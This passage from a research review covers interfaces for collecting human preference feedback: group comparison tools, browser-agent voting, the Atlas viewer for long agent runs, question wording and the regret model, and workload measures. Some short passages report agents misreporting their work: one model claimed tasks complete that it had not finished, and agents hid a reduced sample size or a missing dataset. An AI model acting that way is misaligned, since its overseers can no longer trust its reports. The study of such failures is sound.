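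Clicking an outer segment of the ring chart selects a whole group of recordings, and clicking an inner segment adds or removes a single recording. The two selected groups appear as sets of videos next to the chart. The person can move a video from one group to the other or remove it. They then say which group is closer to the desired behaviour. Coloured lines across the middle of the ring show earlier comparisons so people don't repeat them.

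One answer comparing two groups of recordings produces several preference labels. Groups of six and four recordings have 24 possible pairs between them, but the software stores only six. In general, it stores max(m, n) pairs for groups of m and n recordings, enough for every recording to appear at least once. Kompatscher and colleagues tried storing all m × n pairs, as an earlier system did, but the agents often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

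The saving in clicks depends on the clips in each group being alike. If one of six "walking" clips ends in a fall that the person doesn't notice, a single click on the walking group also stores at least one label marking the fall as preferred. The software groups clips by the robot's joint positions and movements over time, so two clips that differ only in their last few frames can easily end up in the same group.

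Grey lines in the ring suggest which groups to compare next. The software scores possible comparisons with three reward models:

score = disagreement between groups / (r × disagreement within groups + ε)

Disagreement here means how much the three models' predictions vary for pairs of recordings. The ratio r is the larger group's size divided by the smaller group's, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With disagreements of 0.8 between groups and 0.2 within them, two groups of four score about 4. If one group has eight recordings instead, the score falls to 2. People can ignore the suggestions and choose their own comparisons. The chart doesn't show the models' predicted rewards, so that people judge by their own preferences.

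### Simulated users and ten experts

Kompatscher and colleagues compared three simulated users on six tasks, such as hopping and reaching a target, with five training runs for each user and task. One user judged pairs, another judged groups that the software suggested, and a third judged groups it chose itself. In an extra test, all three provided the same number of preferences. The scores in the last column are scaled so that results from different tasks can be combined.

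| Simulated user | Average number of preferences in the main test | Average score with equal numbers of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Judges pairs | 400 | 0.58 |
| Judges suggested groups | 1,209 | −0.003 |
| Chooses its own groups | 690 | 0.92 |

On all six tasks in the main test, the user that chose its own groups did better than the one that judged pairs. The paper reports a statistically significant improvement of 69%. It also reports a 41% improvement for suggested groups and a 28% difference between the two group methods. Since 69 minus 41 is 28, these figures appear to be differences on the scaled score, so 69% would mean 0.69 points and not necessarily 69% more reward.

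The last column shows that a label from a suggested group was less useful than a label from a pair. Suggested groups helped in the main test only because they produced many more labels. Choosing groups freely did best in both tests, although its lead over pairs when the number of labels was equal was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

However, the simulated user chose its groups by their true average rewards and spread its comparisons evenly from bad to good behaviour. A real person sees only an abstract ring until they click on a segment, and has to watch the videos to judge how good each group is. The simulation therefore shows what an ideal choice of groups can achieve if the overview lets people find those groups.

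Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning then used each tool to train Hopper, the one-legged robot. They had seven three-minute rounds per tool, and the software retrained its models between rounds. They judged the clips using the instructions from 2017. With the group tool, they were to follow the suggestions two-thirds of the time.

The group tool produced 87% more preferences than pairwise comparison in the same time. A smaller share of them contradicted the programmed reward (10.8% versus 12.8%), but the number of contradictions still rose by more than half. One click could create several preferences, so the count overstates how many judgments people made.

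The robot learned better from the group tool in seven of ten cases. Its average reward was 1,043 with the group tool and 648 with pairs. Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance because there were so few participants. If the tools were equally good, the group tool would still win at least seven of ten comparisons about 17% of the time. But unlike the FARPLS study, this one measured what the robot learned, so the result is promising evidence that the extra labels were useful.

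The experts rated the group tool as more efficient and useful but harder to use. One participant, who trained the study's best robot, found pairs quicker to judge and "less cognitively demanding". Kompatscher and colleagues recommend the tool for trained, attentive users and for fewer than 200 recordings per round. They also suggest making the ring less abstract by showing a preview or a few typical clips before someone selects a group.

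### Votes on agents that browse the web

A robot clip lasts seconds, but an agent that uses a web browser may work for several minutes. The person has to judge both the result and how the agent got there. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) let people type in a task, such as comparing bus prices on several websites. Two randomly chosen language models then carried it out in separate browsers. The person saw the final answers, a written record of each agent's steps and an animation of what happened on its screen.

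Each person marked every step as correct or incorrect, explained what was wrong with the incorrect ones, and then voted Left, Right or Tie. Anupam and colleagues ignored votes that both agents were bad, because they wanted to know which agent had made more progress even if both failed. The survey took about 35 minutes and produced 109 usable responses.

To measure agreement, the researchers showed 25 of the tasks to new raters, who spent an average of 57 seconds on each choice. These raters agreed with each other 57.6% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had chosen among the three answers at random. Their majority answer matched the original voter's on 63.2% of tasks. That percentage equals 12 out of 19 but doesn't match any whole number out of 25, so it may exclude some tasks.

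With ties excluded, agreement between raters rose to 83%, and the majority always matched the original voter. Anupam and colleagues conclude that people mostly rank the agents in the same way but differ in how large a gap they need to see before choosing one. This explanation is reasonable, but excluding ties also removes many of the hardest cases and raises chance agreement to 50%. The original voters had also written the task and gone through every step before voting, so they may have known more about what they wanted and what went wrong.

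The step ratings revealed problems that votes can't identify, including trouble with pop-up banners. In a follow-up with 80 tasks on the BBC's website, DeepSeek-R1, which received no screenshots, never detected the privacy banner covering part of the page. But it reported its tasks complete more often than the other models, according to a language model that checked the records. R1 had also ranked first in the users' votes, but those were on different tasks, so the results don't show that users were misled by false reports of success. They are still a good reason to show users more than the final answer.

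People judged each step against the goal the agent had set for that step, so an agent could get high step ratings while working towards a pointless goal.

Other voting screens differ mainly in the answers they allow and what they hide. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) shows reports by two anonymous research agents and lets people upvote or downvote individual steps and highlighted passages. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a platform for agents that operate a desktop, with a voting screen that replays both runs and reveals the agents' names only after the vote.

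| Interface | Answers for the whole run | Ratings of parts |
|---|---|---|
| Anupam and colleagues | Left, Right, Tie | each step correct or incorrect, with an explanation |
| *Deep Research Comparator* | Agent A, Agent B, Tie, Both are bad | votes up or down on steps and passages |
| Kovuru and Jannu | either side, tie, both unacceptable, abstain | none described |

Kovuru and Jannu's "Both are bad" option distinguishes two failures from two equally good results, which would otherwise both count as ties. They also send a random share of comparisons to three judges instead of one to measure agreement. Their paper contains only illustrative numbers, so it doesn't show how well the judges agree.

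Position on the screen could also influence a vote. *LH-Bench* (2026) asks people to compare two user interfaces that agents built from the same design, and randomly assigns the interfaces to left and right for every vote. It also hides the agents' names and the scores that language models gave them. A person may still favour the left side, but random placement spreads the effect evenly over the agents.

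### Finding the decisions in a long record

Some agents work for hours without supervision. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace for researchers who give a language-model agent a research question and come back to a finished run. In their study, a run lasted 84 minutes on average and left about 170 items, such as papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings. Atlas helps people understand one run rather than choose between two, but anyone choosing between runs this long would need the same kind of help.

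Atlas displays the run as a tree, with the research question at the root. Each node is one turn of the agent, and branches show the directions it pursued, postponed or ruled out. Clicking a node opens a card explaining what the agent did, what it produced and how the step was meant to help answer the question. The tree also shows the agent's recorded reason for ruling out a direction.

The items appear in six views: a list, a timeline, clusters by topic, a table, a plot with two axes and a graph of how the items relate. An item stays selected when the person changes views, and it links back to the turn that produced it. In an example from the paper, a researcher notices that one cluster of papers is small, switches to the tree and finds that the agent had ruled out that topic because it considered the question too vague.

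Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on questions of their own, one with Atlas and one with a chat window and a file viewer. The chat window contained the same record, including the directions not taken, and participants could ask the agent for summaries. They had 20 minutes for each review. Afterwards they filled in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on perceived workload.

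The median workload was 12.0 with the chat window and 8.8 with Atlas, on a scale from 0 to 20. Thirteen of the 14 participants reported a lower workload with Atlas, mainly because they felt less mental demand, time pressure and frustration. They also rated Atlas higher for understanding the agent's decisions (median 6.0 compared with 3.8) and making sense of its output (6.0 compared with 4.0).

These ratings don't include the effort of learning the tool. Each 20-minute review followed a demonstration and tutorial of the same total length. Even after the tutorial, three people found it easier to keep their place with the chat window, and two of them said they were still getting used to Atlas. When six participants used Atlas for about a week in their own work, most stayed in the chat and didn't discover the other views without help. For someone who reviews one run a month, the tutorial could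 take more time than the display saves.

The study measured ease and perceived understanding, not accuracy, and Suh and colleagues state that it doesn't establish whether Atlas helps people check an agent's work more accurately. The best sign that it might is one case from the week-long trial, in which a participant had gathered from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, then saw in the tree that the agent had never obtained the intended dataset.

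The tree can also look complete when it isn't. In interviews before the study, one researcher said they had discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. If the agent doesn't record such a limit as a decision, the tree has no branch for it, and a reviewer who checks every branch can still miss it. Another participant couldn't tell how Atlas had formed its clusters, which makes it hard to know whether a small cluster reflects a gap in the research or just how the software sorted the papers.

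### When everyone looks where the display points

A preselected answer influences which button people press, while a highlight influences what they look at before they decide. Because people still choose the answer themselves, the stored data doesn't show the highlight's influence. Highlights can make people's answers more consistent without making them better.

Suppose a person wants a robot arm that handles cans gently, but the chart always shows path length. In 70 of 100 pairs, the robot with the shorter path is also the gentler one. Someone who always picks the shorter path will give the same answer whenever a pair is repeated, but will be right only 70% of the time. Someone who ignores the chart and watches closely may be right 85% of the time, with random errors, and would then give the same answer twice only about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). A consistency check would therefore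 rate the first person as more reliable and flag the second as needing a break, even though the second is more accurate.

A shared chart, like prefilled labels, can also raise agreement between people without making them more accurate. FARPLS could have improved consistency by steering people, by helping them see more, or both, and its study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. But people don't always follow a display. In the earlier study that showed volunteers each clip's programmed reward, most of them preferred the lower-scoring clip in ambiguous pairs.

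A researcher could test whether a chart steers people's choices by showing the same pair of recordings to two groups, one with a chart of path length and the other with a chart of pick-up time. Both features are visible in the video, so the charts add little information. If the group with the path-length chart chose the shorter path more often, the chart would be changing how much weight people give to path length. A chart of contact force would make the result harder to interpret, because it would also show people something they couldn't see in the video.

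A researcher could also test whether people notice problems that the display doesn't mark. In FARPLS, the researcher could leave out the button for one collision and count how many people notice the collision, compared with the plain screen. For Atlas, the researcher could put a wrong sample size into a run, without a branch for it in the tree, and see which interface helps more reviewers find it in 20 minutes.

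## How wording, training and displayed information change preferences

A chart beside the clips can change which features people notice, and the wording of the question can change what they judge. "Which path do you prefer?" doesn't specify whether to judge what the agent gained during the clip or how sensibly it acted. Learning from the answer requires assuming one or the other. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways to get people to answer as assumed: displaying extra numbers, training people to follow a rule, and rewording the question.

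### Partial return and regret

Christiano and colleagues applied the Bradley–Terry formula to the total reward in each clip. Researchers call this total the partial return, because a clip covers only part of a run. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed using regret instead, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When every action has a predictable result,

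regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

Here R is the partial return, V(start) is the most reward the agent could collect from the position where the clip begins, and V(end) is the most it could still collect from where the clip ends. The formula for the predicted preference is the same, except that it uses regrets and predicts a preference for the clip with the lower regret.

Suppose a delivery van has to reach a goal six moves away. Each move scores −1, except the move that reaches the goal, which scores 50 and ends the run. A coin adds 1. The van's best possible total is five moves at −1 plus 50 for the sixth, so V(start) is 45. Each clip shows three moves.

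| | Left clip | Right clip |
|---|---|---|
| What the van does | drives away from the goal, with a coin on the last square | drives towards the goal |
| Partial return | −2 | −3 |
| Moves from the goal at the end | 9 | 3 |
| V(end) | 42 | 48 |
| Regret | 45 − (−2 + 42) = 5 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |
| Chance of being preferred, judged by partial return | 73% | 27% |
| Chance of being preferred, judged by regret | 1% | 99% |

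Most people would probably pick the clip on the right because the van gets closer to the goal. Software that assumes people choose by partial return would wrongly learn from that answer that coins are bad, because the coin is the only difference between the two clips within the three moves.

Knox and colleagues give a similar example in which one car speeds towards a wall and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The car about to crash has the higher partial return, because only the scrape is penalised within the clip. Near misses caused the same difficulty in the car-racing study by Kazantzidis and colleagues.

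In a grid game, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's answers better than partial return and led to better learned behaviour. They also proved that unlimited answers based on regret are enough to recover a reward with the same best behaviour as the true reward, while answers based on partial return aren't always enough. But regret is harder to use, because the software has to estimate the best possible future under each reward it considers. The regret model also assumes that people recognise good decisions, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task.

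If people judge by regret while the software assumes partial return, the software learns how much worse each action is than the best one, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). Those scores can still guide the van on the same map, but they could be wrong on a map where a road is closed, because the best action may have changed even though coins and goals are worth the same.

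### Three interventions in a delivery game

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a delivery game like the one in the example. The map also had roadblocks, brick roads with a loss of 2 per move, and sheep that ended the run with a loss of 50. Participants learned these values and drove the van on practice maps before judging any clips. The researchers knew the values, so they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip, but they hid the values from the learning software. They discarded "can't tell" answers.

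The percentages below are the share of answers that matched the intended standard, either higher partial return or lower regret. For the last column, the researchers trained reward models on samples of the answers and counted how often the resulting behaviour was close to the best possible. They compared these counts without a significance test.

| Intervention | Intended standard | Control group | With intervention | Significant difference | Better learned behaviour than control |
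|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers displayed | partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | yes | yes |
| Numbers displayed | regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | yes | yes |
| Training | partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | yes | no |
| Training | regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | yes | yes |
| Training, then a new game | partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | yes | yes |
| Training, then a new game | regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | no | yes |
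| New wording | partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | yes | yes |
| New wording | regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | no | yes |

In all four control groups, more answers matched regret than partial return. A designer could therefore have the software assume that people answer according to regret, rather than try to change how they answer, though this would take more computing.

### Displaying the numbers

In the experiment with displayed numbers, 124 people each judged between 35 and 50 pairs of clips, answering "Which shows better behavior?" One group saw each clip's partial return, labelled "score". Another saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", with the two values used to calculate it. The control group saw only the clips. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but the share of answers that matched the displayed measure was 20 to 27 percentage points higher than in the control group.

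This works only as a demonstration. To display either number, the designer must already know the reward that the answers are meant to teach.

### Training people to apply a rule

The training experiment had ten people per group, each judging 50 pairs of clips. One trained group learned to calculate the partial return, and the regret group learned to calculate the best final score still possible after a clip. That score is enough to compare regrets when both clips start in the same place. Both groups then practised with feedback. The partial-return group was also warned against choosing a path because the van might score higher later.

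The researchers changed the question as well, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of wording:

- **Control:** "Which path do you prefer?"
- **Partial return:** "which path has the highest score so far?"
- **Regret:** "which path has the highest biggest possible final score"

Training people on partial return made many more of their answers match that rule, but the resulting driving was poor. Most pairs showed clips of equal length, which can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward, as Frye and Feige had pointed out. Here, such a constant can make endless driving earn more reward than reaching the goal. Driving improved when the researchers added 50 artificial answers about pairs in which one van reached the goal early. Getting people to follow the assumed rule is therefore not enough if the clips leave out information the software needs.

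Some of the effect of regret training may have come from a better understanding of the game. The researchers excluded people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which removed nine of 19 people from the control group and nine of 19 from the partial-return group, but only one of 11 from the regret group. Both models also fitted the regret group's answers better than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider this kind of effect small, because each model best fitted the answers of the people trained to follow it.

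Training also lengthens a session from about 15 minutes to about 30, judging by the payments to participants, which the researchers based on how long people took in a pilot study.

In a follow-up, people learned the rule in the delivery game and then judged clips of a spaceship in a game with different rewards. Those trained on partial return kept applying it, but training on regret made no difference to the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the lack of effect to mental strain. On a seven-point scale from very easy to very difficult, the regret group rated staying focused at 2.4 and the partial-return group at 1.2. The difference was statistically significant, but 2.4 is still fairly easy, so strain may not be the whole explanation. The control group's answers already matched regret 73% of the time, so there was also less room for improvement.

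The learned behaviour improved in the regret group even though the answers matched regret no better than before. With only ten people per group, other differences between the answers could have caused the improvement, so the table's last column is weaker evidence than the percentages.

### Changing only the question

Rewording the question is the cheapest of the three interventions. Nine people per group received the same introduction to the game and then saw one of these questions:

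- **Control:** "Which path do you prefer?"
- **Partial return:** "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- **Regret:** "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about immediate outcomes raised the share of matching answers by ten percentage points. With the question about decision-making, the share fell slightly, but the change was not significant. The paper's summary table lists this as a small improvement, but the detailed figures don't support that.

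The significance tests treat every answer as independent, although each person gave about 50. Two or three people with unusual habits could account for much of a ten-point difference between groups of nine. The results also come only from people who understood the game well, because 33 of the 60 original participants failed the checks and were excluded.

The researchers repeated the experiment with ten people per group on a map with tunnels, which moved the van to another tunnel at random. Once chance plays a part, a good decision can turn out badly. Regret then measures the quality of the decisions, using what each action could be expected to achieve. Another measure, the change in expected return, takes luck into account:

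change in expected return = R + V(end) − V(start)

Entering a tunnel close to the goal is a mistake because the van may come out far away. If the van happens to come out next to the goal, the clip still has positive regret, but its change in expected return is good. To encourage people to judge clips by this change, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

Neither that question nor the one about decision-making moved answers significantly towards its intended standard. Matches with the change in expected return rose from 67.8% to 69.4%, and matches with regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2%. On a measure of fit that uses the predicted probabilities, the question about where to start moved answers significantly towards regret, which the researchers had not intended. They chose the wordings for the original experiment by voting among themselves. A pilot study asking people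 what they thought each question meant might have produced better wordings.

### What people believe the agent can do

The regret model assumes that the agent will act perfectly after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that people instead judge an action by what they think the agent can do. For example, a road along a cliff edge may be the best route for an expert driver, but a clumsy driver is safer on a longer road inland.

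The model values an action by the future the person expects instead of the best possible future. Suppose a safe action is worth 0, while a risky one leads to a situation where the agent either wins 1 or loses 1. If the person expects the agent to win 90% of the time, the risky action is worth 0.8. At 40%, it is worth −0.2, and the person should prefer the safe action.

The ideal belief is the one whose answers lead to the best agent that training can produce from the available questions. Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from a mistaken belief. If the person misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, the trained agent's expected reward falls by at most

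δ / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much each step counts compared with the one before. With δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 20. The proof assumes one-step clips, error-free answers, and a simple policy that follows every answer. It gives an upper limit on the harm from mistaken beliefs but doesn't show how much harm they usually cause.

In a simulated grid with cliffs, the researchers varied how often the agent moved at random and how often a simulated labeller believed it did. When the agent never moved at random, the average reward was 7.92 if the labeller believed this and 3.49 if the labeller believed that 10% of moves were random. When 50% of moves were random, the average reward was −7.36 if the labeller believed this and −8.45 if the labeller believed that none were. The mistaken belief therefore lowered the reward much more in the first case than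 in the second. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels, but when 10% of moves were random, assuming that none were worked better.

### The self-driving survey

To test whether beliefs affect real people's answers, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to judge clips from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car obey the rules and overtake safely. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the driving in these clips was legal, but one car in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. In one pair, for example, one car overtook a slow vehicle and the other stayed behind it.

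Before moving on from each pair, people had to rate which clip they preferred and by how much, state how confident they were and explain their reasoning. The form had no arrows or words such as "left", "right", "first" and "second", in case these biased people towards one clip. The software shuffled the order of the pairs and of the clips within each pair.

After quality checks, the researchers randomly removed people to make the groups equal, which left 138 people, 46 in each group. They averaged each person's ratings, using only answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crashes chose more cautious driving than those who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crashes would be more cautious about 65% of the time, excluding ties. Neither group differed significantly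 from the people who had seen no video.

The confidence filter makes this result less certain, because the videos may also have changed which answers people felt sure about. The crashes may have made people think about danger in general without changing their opinion of this car. Before the comparisons, participants who had watched a video wrote which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated these comments for safety. The ratings were lower after the crash video, but people who have just seen a crash are likely to mention safety anyway. Showing another group a crash by a human driver would help distinguish general thoughts of danger from a changed opinion of this car. The written reasons for each preference might also help, but the paper reports no analysis of them.

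Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling people about an agent's known limitations, or regularly showing them typical recordings of the current agent while it learns. Early recordings could make people too cautious, though, because their beliefs should ideally match what the agent will be able to do after training. A designer would need to explain how much improvement to expect.

### Removing noise or replacing a view

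Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their interventions leave a person's underlying reward unchanged and affect only how the person turns it into an answer. In the van example, someone can truthfully say that the left clip has better immediate outcomes and that the right clip reflects better decision-making. Software can learn from both answers if it has a record of which question each one addressed. The researchers suggest collecting both kinds, because partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing, while regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

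This argument assumes that people have a settled reward before they are asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* disputes that for unfamiliar or value-laden questions, where people may construct their preferences as they answer. The delivery game can't resolve this, because the researchers had taught participants what coins, roads and goals were worth, so they had no opinions of their own for the interface to replace.

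Even so, people didn't always agree with the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those trained on regret rated their agreement at 6.3, and those trained on partial return rated it at 4.2. Both groups still followed their rule in about 75% of answers, so the partial-return group probably gave some answers that went against their own idea of the better path. This can happen with the question "which path has the highest score so far?" because a person can work out the correct answer and still prefer the other path. In a task where people haven't been taught values, such as judging how comfortable a drive is, they would have no score to add up.

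Dandekar and colleagues distinguish honest guidance from manipulation by whether the recordings represent the agent's real behaviour. This test can identify a misleading video, but truthful information can also influence people's answers. In the experiment with displayed numbers, both groups saw accurate figures, yet their answers moved towards different standards.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* lists four signs of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time and under equivalent wordings, predicts what the person does, and fits their related attitudes. The wording test doesn't apply directly here, because judging "immediate outcomes" is a different task from judging "decision-making". Stability isn't enough, since a well-trained person could apply someone else's rule consistently for months. Checking whether a preference predicts what people do is more useful, provided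 the test doesn't favour either standard.

Complete runs would make such a test possible. No reward can be earned after a run ends, so V(end) is 0 and regret is V(start) − R. Partial return and regret therefore always rank two complete runs the same way if the runs start from the same point in a simulator without chance events.

A researcher could recruit people with their own views on driving, without teaching them a score. Everyone would first choose between complete drives. Randomly assigned groups would then judge short clips using the question about immediate outcomes, the one about decision-making, or a neutral one. The software would learn a reward from the answers to each reworded question, using the formula that matches that question. A week later, everyone would choose between complete drives again, with neutral wording and no extra information.

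If the wording only changes how people express settled values, the rewards learned from the two reworded questions should predict these later choices about equally well. People's choices between complete drives should also change no more than in the neutral group. A larger change would mean the session had altered their views. If the choices stayed the same but one learned reward predicted them badly, the answers it was learned from were probably a poor guide to what people wanted, or people hadn't understood the question as intended.

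Another group could learn an arbitrary rule, such as always preferring the drive with fewer lane changes. If they followed their rule as closely as the others followed theirs, a high share of answers matching the taught rule would mainly show that people do what they are taught.

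## How the burden on the user is measured

Training people to follow a rule roughly doubled the length of a session in the delivery game, but counting answers would not show this because everyone judged the same number of pairs. Every measure of burden leaves something out, so how demanding a screen appears can depend on the measure used.

### Counting and timing answers

The number of queries is easy to count and shows how much data a learning method needs. But a single click and a five-minute Minecraft form each count as one query. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* points out that 100 comparisons require a person to watch 200 clips, while 100 ratings require only 100.

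Counts can also leave out answers that people gave. The main text of the same paper says that participants provided 100 ratings per robot. According to its appendix, they rated 159 clips of one robot and 115 of another, and the researchers then drew 100 at random for training. In the crowd study by Metcalf and colleagues, each label combined the answers of 50 people.

Seconds per query corrects for the size of the task, but a session can still be very long even when this figure is low. In the car-racing study, people using ReQueST labelled every step of a clip, at 1.66 seconds per label. The table compares this figure with those for DROPJ and its screen with one safety reason.

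| | ReQueST | DROPJ |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for the best model | 3,675 | 500 |
| Seconds per answer | 1.66 | 7.88 |
| Time spent answering | 102 min | 66 min |
| Time spent getting the clips | 242 min of waiting | 5 min of driving |
| Total | 344 min | 71 min |

Each ReQueST answer took about a fifth as long, but the whole session took almost five times as long. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* counts the wait as computing time, so its table of total times shows 102 minutes against 66. Waiting is less tiring than judging clips, but a three-minute gap is too short for most other work. It makes sense to report waiting and answering times separately and then add them up. The total should also include time spent on instructions, practice and skipped queries.

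### The cost of interrupting someone

A question that takes two seconds to answer can be a much greater burden if it interrupts another task. Researchers who study software that asks its users for help call this burden the "bother cost", which covers annoyance and the effort of returning to the earlier task.

One way to model it is to let the cost of each interruption fade over time:

bother so far = Σ βᵗ

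Each earlier question adds β^t to the burden, where t is the number of minutes since it was asked and β is a number below 1. With β = 0.8, questions asked one, two and three minutes ago add up to 1.95, while questions asked five, ten and fifteen minutes ago add up to 0.47. Both users have been asked three questions, but another question would bother the first user more.

β is hard to choose, and it will differ between people and situations. The formula also ignores what the person is doing, although a question is a greater burden at a junction than on an empty road. Myers and colleagues used a simpler version for questions during a drive, a threshold that counts every question as the same burden.

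Kazantzidis and colleagues point out that a live system has to find the right moment to ask a question and then pause the agent's task. Questions about recordings mostly avoid these problems because people can answer when it suits them.

### How NASA-TLX is scored

Time and error counts don't show how hard people worked. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic TLX*, note that someone may keep errors low through extra effort. Researchers can gauge spare attention by asking people to respond to a sound while they work, but this adds to the workload. They can also measure pupil size or brain signals, but this requires special equipment, and there is no consensus on which signals are reliable. Most researchers therefore use questionnaires.

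NASA-TLX has six scales from 0 to 100, marked in steps of five. Higher numbers mean more workload, so a high number on the performance scale means the person thinks they did badly. In the original method, people also see all 15 pairs of scales and choose which one in each pair contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they choose it.

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
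|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| **Total** | **260** | **15** | **840** |

The unweighted score is 260 / 6 = 43.3, and the weighted score is 840 / 15 = 56.0. The weighted score is higher because this person gave the most weight to the scales they rated highest. Clicking through clips takes little physical effort, so the physical scale usually lowers the unweighted score of a feedback screen. Kuo and colleagues report that most researchers now skip the weights, because collecting them takes time and the benefit is unclear. Either method can be used to compare two screens, as long as the researcher uses the same one for both.

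Scores from different versions of the questionnaire are harder to compare. Suh and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 20 for Atlas and found a median workload of 8.8, while the rating study used a scale from 1 to 7 and found a mean of 2.05. On a 0–100 scale, these are 44 and 17.5. (Dividing 2.05 by 7 would give 29, which is wrong because the scale starts at 1.) But the conversion doesn't correct for differences in how people used the scales. One step on the seven-point version equals almost 17 points on the original, so someone who would have marked 25 has to choose the equivalent of 17 or 33. The wording at the ends of a scale also affects which score people choose.

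Two people using the same version of an interface may score the same burden differently, one giving it 40 and the other 60. The most reliable comparison is to have each person use both versions, in random order, and fill in the same form after each.

### Usability and long-term burden

Usability questionnaires assess the tool more than the work. In the best-known, the System Usability Scale, users rate their agreement with ten statements, such as that the system was easy to use. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. A two-button screen could score very well even if the clips are almost impossible to tell apart, because the difficulty comes from comparing the clips rather than using the buttons.

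The User Burden Scale, from 2016, has 20 questions about six kinds of burden: difficulty of use, physical, time and social, mental and emotional, privacy, and financial. It suits a system that people live with for weeks, such as a household robot that keeps asking for feedback and records the home to do so. After a single session of giving feedback on racing clips, the questions about money and social life would reveal little, and their low scores would make the total burden look reassuringly low.

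### Eight people rating clips

In the rating study, participants watched one clip at a time and gave each a number. They chose their own scale, with at least two levels, and could extend it if they saw a clip worse than any before. Some used four levels and others up to twelve. They could replay clips, and the instructions encouraged them to skip any they felt unsure about.

Seven of the eight participants rated clips of Reacher, the robot arm, and six rated clips of the one-legged Hopper, so five rated both. The study took about an hour. Anyone who rated both sets in that time spent an average of at most 13 seconds on each clip.

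| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Mean |
|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.29 |
| Physical demand | 1.57 |
| Hurried | 1.71 |
| Effort | 2.29 |
| Insecure | 1.29 |
| Success (higher is better) | 4.86 |
| **Overall workload** | **2.05** |

The overall score matches the other figures only if success is reversed from 4.86 to 3.14. Without the reversal, the average would be 2.34.

The researchers conclude that rating clips is a feasible form of feedback, which seems fair for a session of this length. But they added the questionnaire partway through, so only five of the eight participants filled it in. The means are all multiples of one seventh, which five forms can't produce, so two people probably filled in a form for each robot. Seven of the eight participants worked in computing or AI, including three in reinforcement learning.

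The study had no screen that asked users to choose between two clips, so it can't show whether rating one clip is easier. The paper cites White and colleagues (2024) for the claim that it is. The study also measured what the robots learned. Its new training method did better than an older one when both used the same people's ratings, which is evidence about the training method but not about the screen.

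### What a slow answer means

A person may answer slowly because the clips were hard to follow, because they had no clear preference, or because they were interrupted. Researchers who use response time to measure strength of preference assume that slow answers usually come from the lack of a clear preference.

The usual model is called drift diffusion. It treats a decision as a marker that starts at 0 and moves towards one option or the other. The marker drifts at a speed equal to the difference in reward, while random noise pushes it both ways. In the version in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), the person answers when the marker reaches ½ or −½. With d for the difference R₁ − R₂, this gives

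P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

average decision time = tanh(d/2) / (2d)

The first line is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The two lines together give the difference in reward directly:

d = (P(first preferred) − ½) / average decision time

| Difference in reward | Chance of choosing the better clip | Average decision time, compared with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
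| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 33% |

Choices alone hardly distinguish a utility difference of 3 from one of 6. In 20 answers, a person would pick the better clip about 19 times with a difference of 3 and 20 times with a difference of 6. Decision time, however, falls by almost half between the two. This is why *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds response times most helpful for queries with strong preferences.

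*Preference Learning with Response Time* proves a related result for rewards that are weighted sums of features, like those in the driving simulator. As rewards get larger, error grows exponentially for methods that use only choices, but only polynomially for methods that also use response times. Experiments with preferences between images supported the theory. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that choices alone aren't always enough for a model to adapt to a new kind of person from a few example answers, and that adding response times solves the problem. The proof assumes that several annotators share exactly the same reward, which is unlikely with real people.

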